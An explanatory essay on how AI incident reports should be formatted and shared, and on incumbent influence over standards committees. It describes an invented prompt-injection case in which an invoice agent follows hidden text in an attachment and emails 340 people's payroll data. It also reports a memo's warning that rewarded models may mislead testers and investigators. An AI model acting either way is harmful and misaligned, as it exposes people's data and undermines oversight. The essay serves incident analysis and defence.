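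A law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain* lists its main protections, which cover trade secrets, legal liability, use by regulators and public-records requests. The law would probably not apply to an incident like the false homicide tip, which was not a cyber threat. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbor arrangements" to encourage early, candid reports about advanced AI.

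### Turning incidents into engineering requirements

McGregor's proposal needs no new law. He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. For the filters, the requirement might be "ask for confirmation if the basket holds more items than the customer requested", which doesn't identify a particular customer, loss or date. US rules of evidence also partly support this approach, because a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety fix to prove negligence.

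The shop's agent would improve, but other shops would learn nothing unless the company published the requirement. Similarly, United's pilots had told their own company. A published requirement would show researchers what the company had fixed, but not how often the fault had occurred or whom it had hurt. McGregor presents no results and is still working on the design with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

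He advises governments to start with AI security incidents and to label the data as security data. Governments have collected such data for decades, and he expects less political resistance to it than to data that could increase powerful companies' liability. Starting there would cover many prompt injections but would, at least at first, leave out the benefits system that wrongly accused families of fraud.

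### One record in three views

In an invented incident, an accounting firm uses an AI agent to process invoices. On 20 May, an engineer at the agent's developer warns that the agent follows instructions hidden in attachments. On 9 June, someone sends an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent emails the payroll details of 340 people to a stranger. The developer expects to release a fix on 30 June.

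| Field | Public (TLP:CLEAR) | Peer developers (TLP:AMBER) | Regulator (TLP:AMBER+STRICT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | E-118 | E-118 | E-118 |
| Date | June | 9 June | 9 June, 14:10 UTC |
| Organisation running the agent | An accounting firm | An accounting firm | The firm's name |
| Product, model and versions | Withheld until 30 June | Given | Given |
| Harm | Private data of 340 people disclosed | Same | Same; the firm holds the list of names |
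| How the attack worked | Hidden text in an attachment | Harmless sample file that triggers the fault | Attacker's original file |
| System prompt | Withheld | The two sentences about attachments | Full text |
| Activity log | Developer holds it until 9 December | Same | Copy |
| When the developer learned of the weakness | Withheld | Withheld | 20 May |

The public can count the incident and see how many people it affected. After 30 June, other customers can check whether they use the same version. Other developers can test their own agents with the sample file immediately, and the AMBER label lets them warn business customers who need to know. Only the regulator can see that the developer knew of the weakness for 20 days before the attack.

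The format should have separate entries for "withheld" and "unknown". A researcher could then count how often companies withhold the date they learned of a weakness.

The 340 people can see only the public view, although the warning of 20 May probably matters more to them than to any other developer. The regulator could send them that date when its investigation ends. But if the engineer had written the warning as part of a protected safety review, a law as broad as the Patient Safety Act might let the developer withhold the date permanently. To prevent this, a legislature would have to exempt the date from the protection.

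## Who sets the standard and what they leave out

The record of the invoice agent incident had a field for the date of the engineer's warning, so readers could see that the developer had withheld it. If the people who write a format leave out such a field, companies don't have to withhold the information, and readers may never notice that it is missing. Critics expect AI incident formats to have such gaps because large AI companies can afford to send the most people to the committees that write the formats.

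One fear is a *lowest-common-denominator standard*, which contains only what every participant already does or will accept. For example, if three AI developers each brought a list of what they already record, the format would contain only the items on all three lists and any others that all three would accept.

| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Shared format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
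| Date and time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approval settings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| User's messages | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each developer records five of the six fields, but the shared format has only three. A record of the water-filter purchase in this format would include the model's version but not the call to the search tool, which had listed packs of six as single filters.

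The problem gets worse as more developers take part, because a given field is less likely to appear in all their records. If each developer has a 90% chance of recording the field, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them record it is 0.9ⁿ. That is 73% for three developers, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty.

A format can have a small core without being a lowest common denominator. The core for the filters has only thirteen fields because a customer can't know more, and a profile can still require more from the shop. A lowest-common-denominator format omits fields because a company that could supply them doesn't, or would rather not.

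A format can leave things out even if nobody acts selfishly. The OECD's staff favoured criteria already common in existing resources, which made a field for an AI agent's tools unlikely, whatever any company wanted.

### The case against incumbents

The argument that *incumbents*, the companies already dominant in a market, will weaken a format has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Standards bodies work by consensus, so a determined participant can keep a field out.
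2. Incumbents supply most of the experts.
3. Incumbents gain from fields that cost them little or hide their failures.
4. The agreed format will therefore miss what matters most to outsiders.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody outside the committee can add the missing fields. Regulators sometimes can.

### Consensus, delay and installed bases

Most industrial standards are voluntary, and private committees write them by consensus, as Yates and Murphy explain. ISO treats a text as agreed when no important interest keeps opposing it on a substantial issue, so agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. A large developer that objected to a field for tool calls would probably count as an important interest, while one unhappy customer would not.

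Economists have mostly studied how long it takes to agree on a standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization*, model the process as a war of attrition. Each side prefers its own design, neither can pay the other to give way, and the side that holds out longer wins. The delay can be useful if supporters of the better design are willing to wait longer, but sometimes it would be better to pick a design at random immediately. In this model, the losing side gives up instead of negotiating to cut parts of the standard, so the standard arrives late but doesn't necessarily leave much out.

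Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether commercial stakes delay standards, using data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. He compared proposed standards with documents from the same committees that were not meant to become standards, so companies had less reason to fight over them. His results link a slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became commercial. He had earlier estimated that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days of delay, so the 30-point rise during the 1990s would have added roughly eight months.

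The IETF's median time to publication kept rising, from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022, although the documents stayed about the same length. Perkins (2024) suggests that growing technical complexity or the maturing of the field may be the cause, so commercial conflict may explain only part of the increase.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the 1980s why companies may also be slow to adopt a standard once it exists. In an invented example, five developers each have their own incident format. Switching to a common format costs each developer $6 million, and each then gains $2 million for every other developer that uses it. If all five switch, each gains $8 million and ends up $2 million ahead. But a developer that switches alone loses $6 million, so if each doubts that the others will follow, all five may keep their own formats.

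Suppose one of the five has a much larger *installed base*, meaning the systems, data and trained staff that depend on its old format, and would have to spend $9 million to switch. It would lose $1 million even if everyone switched, and the other four would only break even if they switched without it. It can therefore press the committee to adopt something close to its own format. (Farrell and Saloner found that the opposite can happen, when new users rush to a new standard and strand those who depend on the old one.) Few AI developers have years of structured incident records yet, so this pressure is probably still weak, but it will grow as they build their own systems.

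None of this work measures which fields a standard lacks. However, a committee can settle a dispute over a field more easily than one over two rival designs, because it can make the field optional. The objector then agrees, but a record without the field is still valid. This is probably the main way consensus harms an incident format, and most of the OECD's fields are already optional.

### Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee

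The most detailed figures on who writes AI standards concern JTC 21, the European committee that drafts technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be members of the committee.

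| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the 143 listed members. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, although Microsoft and IBM had four employees each on the list. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

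In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry still had the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no official figures. But it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission didn't say how many members had answered or whether "independents" included self-employed consultants.

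It is unclear whether incumbents supply most of the experts. A head count is also a poor measure of who does the work. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the drafts and at most five wrote them. National delegations vote, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

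Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules on conflicts of interest and public membership lists that it uses for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to the conflict rules, but publishing members' employers and clients would not exclude anyone.

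In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman called the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership lists a significant issue. In November she found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the standards before approving them. The title of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates that she still wanted more openness about the drafting.

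### Documented influence and suspicion

The clearest dispute over content concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A Microsoft employee who had edited it also became editor of the corresponding European project. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. But the standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission also judged the standard unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management.

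The evidence for company influence varies a good deal from one claim to the next.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A Microsoft employee edited both the international and the European text | Documented role |
| Microsoft co-hosted one plenary meeting, and Amazon sponsored another | Documented events |
| ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act | The Commission's own assessment |
| US companies pushed for it anyway | One anonymous expert |
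| Employees of one company, in different national delegations, support each other's comments | A named consumer representative and an anonymous expert |
| Companies caused delays on purpose | Suspicion of some interviewees |
| Companies removed fields from an AI incident format | No evidence in *Bias baked in* |

The case gives some support to the worry about incumbents, but the unsuitable text was not adopted, because the committee could check it against requirements already set in law. An incident format has no such protection unless a law or regulator first specifies what a record must show.

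JTC 21's work covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires companies to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but JTC 21 is not writing a format for the reports. The fields could come from ISO. Most of the 11 AI documents that the European bodies had published by June 2025 were adoptions of ISO/IEC texts, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Whoever shapes the international standard may therefore shape the European one too.

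### Information blocking in medicine

Medicine has better evidence on whether incumbents gain from limiting what others can see. Companies that sell electronic health record systems can lose customers if hospitals can easily move their data to a competitor. In 2015 ONC, the US government's health-IT office, warned Congress about *information blocking*, in which a vendor or hospital knowingly and unreasonably interferes with the exchange of records. The warning relied largely on complaints, and ONC had received about 60 of them in the previous year.

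Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) surveyed people who run exchanges, the organisations that pass records between hospitals. Of the 60 who replied (57% of those asked), half said vendors routinely blocked information, and a quarter said the same of hospitals. The Health Care Blog's *Information Blocking Under Attack* (2017) lists products with limited interoperability (49%) and high fees unrelated to cost (47%) as the most common complaints.

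A later survey of 89 health information exchanges had similar results. Becker's Hospital Review's *Most EHR vendors still applying information blocking practices, study finds* reports that 55% of the exchanges said vendors blocked information at least some of the time, and 42% reported unreasonably high prices. ONC's *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges* notes that the survey came before the final rules on information blocking, so its questions did not cover every legal criterion.

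ONC chose exchanges because they deal with many vendors and can observe how those vendors behave. But some exchanges also compete with vendors. *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability*, based on interviews in Ohio, lists competition from vendors' own networks as one reason regional exchanges declined. An exchange that is losing members may be quick to see a high price as blocking. A survey of more than 100 small health-IT companies, described in a HIT Consultant article, also found that blocking was real, but that it varied widely and was not always the big vendors' fault. The article's author works for a division of a health-records vendor.

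These surveys support the idea that incumbents can gain from withholding information, but they don't show incumbents cutting fields from a standard. A vendor could support every field and still charge so much for a connection that nobody would use it.

Companies may also make it easier to bring data in than to take it out. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange* explains that a medical practice may want to make it easy for new patients to join and hard for existing ones to leave. An AI company could do something similar with incident software that imports every field from other formats but exports only the core fields. A test that only imports a file would not detect this.

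Congress banned information blocking in health care in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for software developers. Enforcement against developers began only in September 2023, and penalties for hospitals followed in 2024. When the health department promised a crackdown in September 2025, it had apparently announced no fines. A law can forbid companies to obstruct a format, but enforcement of this one was delayed for longer than AI agents have been on the market.

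### Where incumbents helped

The same vendors also made exchange easier. Epic, one of the largest, has its own network, and every hospital that joins must accept all of its "Rules of the Road". *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems* points out that this spares competing hospitals from negotiating terms with one another. *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* found that hospitals using Epic were more likely to send care summaries electronically when patients moved to another provider. The median hospital did so in only 33% of cases between 2014 and 2016.

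But the network may divide Epic's customers from everyone else. Several of Epic's competitors founded their own network, CommonWell, in 2013, and the two sides didn't agree to connect until late 2016. The same could happen in AI if each large developer runs an incident-sharing scheme for its own business customers. Shops that use one company's models would quickly learn from each other about a faulty search tool, but a shop using the same tool with a different model wouldn't hear about it.

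The Argonaut Project is the best case for letting incumbents set a standard. HL7, several hospitals and vendors including Epic and Cerner started it in December 2014 to speed up the use of FHIR. They began with a limited set of data that federal rules already defined, such as medications, allergies and test results, and tested exchanging it between real products. Their guide became the basis for the main US profile of FHIR, which a 2020 federal rule required certified software to support.

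A committee without vendors would probably have taken longer to learn what worked in their products. But the vendors did not choose the minimum content by themselves, because the government had already listed the data. This suggests that incumbents should have a large role in the engineering and a smaller one in deciding what a record must contain.

Researchers at the Regenstrief Institute, a non-profit in Indiana, started the LOINC vocabulary in 1994 and let anyone use it for free. Laboratories could adopt it without giving a competitor control of their codes. MedDRA grew out of the British drug regulator's vocabulary. Regulators and industry associations now govern it through ICH, and the EU and Japan require companies to use it. Companies pay a subscription that rises with their revenue, while regulators pay nothing.

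Drug companies have a say in how MedDRA develops, yet it is far more detailed than the minimum that everyone could agree on. Regulators needed the detail and could insist on it. The companies needed it too, because they had to send the same report to several countries.

### Who is shaping the AI incident formats

The OECD, not an AI company, asked for ISO/IEC 25870, the draft standard for AI incident reports. The draft's editor, Garris, works at NIST. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a Huawei vice-president chaired the parent committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Companies could therefore influence the draft, but there is no public evidence that they have weakened it.

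The draft's history so far also doesn't fit the lowest-common-denominator argument very well. The list of elements has grown, and its weak description of agents comes from the OECD's choices. But the draft aims for a "minimally sufficient" set, and the hardest bargaining may come later, when countries vote. Comparing successive drafts would test the argument better. If elements about tools or evidence disappeared or became optional, and the comments showed who had asked for this, that would document influence that is now only suspected.

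The Frontier Model Forum is more clearly a company project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and one of its purposes is to let developers share safety information. In its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, the Forum lists three kinds of information that it handles:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model
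- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons

The hidden text that made the invoice agent send out payroll details would fit the first category. The false homicide tip and the benefits system that wrongly accused families of fraud would not fit any category well. The Forum exists to deal with threats to advanced models and has no part in mandatory reporting, so these gaps needn't be an attempt to hide anything. But if governments copied its categories into a general format, that format would leave out most ordinary harm to customers and the public.

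Another industry group asks companies to keep much more information. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends expanding monitoring to include prompt logs, content filters and traces of tool use. The prompt logs and traces would supply two of the fields missing from the three developers' shared format, the user's messages and the tool calls. But the recommendation concerns what a company records for its own use, and the framework's advice on sharing mentions anonymised attack techniques. Incumbents may be willing to log evidence that they would not want in a shared record, so it makes sense to ask them about logging and sharing separately.

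Some detailed fields could even benefit a large developer. A full description of the shop's scaffold and approval settings would help explain the filter purchase, but it would also draw attention to the shop's mistakes. If the format had ten fields for the shop's software and one for the developer's model, an analyst who counted causes would probably conclude that shops were usually to blame.

### Open models and small deployers

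A committee of large developers may also forget some of the people who need to report. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for New York State from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that the original developer often can't observe incidents with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the business that deploys the agent.

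If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own server, the developer would have no session 7740 and no log, so a format that required the developer's session identifier would exclude the incident. The format could instead include a field for whoever held the log, where the shop could enter its own name. It would also need to record whether the shop had modified the model, since a modified copy may no longer behave like the original.

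Matias and Zhang also object to laws that cover only models trained with a great deal of computing power. They would rather judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The largest developers might have no record of such an attack.

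Their memo also warns that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, incident records need to label an agent's own explanation separately from the activity log. Small businesses are especially likely to rely on such explanations because they may have no one who can read the log.

Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until someone develops standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. ETSI had already published a specification when they wrote this, but it has no fields for an agent's tools or permissions, so much of their criticism still applies.

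### When a demanding format favours incumbents

Incumbents may also support a format that is too demanding. Suppose a shop with annual sales of $1.5 million has to spend $90,000 a year, or 6% of sales, on log storage and part of an engineer's time to meet a detailed agent format. If the same format cost a developer with sales of $10 billion a hundred times as much, that would be only 0.09% of its sales. The developer could accept the cost and gain if smaller competitors left the market.

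The shop might instead pay the developer to file its reports. This would save money, but the developer would control which facts reached the regulator, including those about its own model.

In Europe, the testimony mostly suggests a preference for lighter standards. The chair of JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred descriptions of good practice to enforceable requirements. An expert explained that requirements cost industry a lot of money. A civil-liberties researcher who had taken part in the work said that companies offer their internal policies as a starting point, and that they can comply more easily with a standard that stays close to those policies.

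Both worries can therefore be true of the same format. It could demand pages of documentation that a large company already produces and still omit the date the company first learned of a fault. Counting the fields wouldn't reveal this. It would be more informative to list, for each required field, who already has the information, how hard it would be for everyone else to obtain, and whom it might embarrass.

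### Remedies

Paying outsiders to take part has had some success in Europe. The EU gives the four recognised organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and lack of expertise still limit what these organisations can do. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

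Money also doesn't provide votes or automatic access to ISO/IEC, where the incident standard is being developed. Outsiders can also lose influence when a deadline approaches. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European standards bodies asked JTC 21 to let small groups of "already active experts" finish key drafts. They also allowed publication without a final formal vote if the public consultation had ended in a positive vote. This probably saves months, but it favours people who could already afford to attend.

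A legal minimum doesn't depend on consensus, so a developer can't block a required field by holding out in a committee. It can still leave out a lot. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires little more than a date and a short statement. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, members of the public use the same reporting mechanism as developers, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which few members of the public could know. Legislators would do better to require a few facts and leave the technical profile to a body that can revise it, much as US health regulators did with FHIR.

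**An open registry of extensions** would let a consumer group or a small shop publish a field for tool calls without the committee's permission. The registry could also show how many records used each extension, which would make it harder to claim that nobody needed the field. But companies could ignore the registry, and large ones could fill it with fields for their own products. It works best if the committee must decide on any widely used extension and publish its reasons.

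Revising the format on a fixed schedule lowers the stakes of each decision. MedDRA and LOINC each have two releases a year, so someone who fails to get a code accepted can try again within months. If people hold out in a dispute because the result will last a decade, more frequent revisions should make them give way sooner. However, frequent revisions favor organizations that can attend every round. A company with full-time standards staff can keep asking for the removal of a field it dislikes, while a charity may manage one round in four. Publishing each request along with the requester's employer would help, and Matias and Zhang similarly call for strong standards on documenting conflicts of interest.

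**Tests by outside users** would find missing fields without anyone having to prove why they were left out. Before approving a format, the committee could give finished records to a consumer organisation, a small shop, a regulator and an academic researcher. It would ask them questions the records ought to answer, such as whether the agent could pay without approval, which tool supplied the wrong information and when the developer first knew. The testers should work with records exported from the companies' own software, because one-way sharing would otherwise go unnoticed. If most of the testers couldn't answer a question, the committee would have to add the missing field or publish its reasons for leaving it out.
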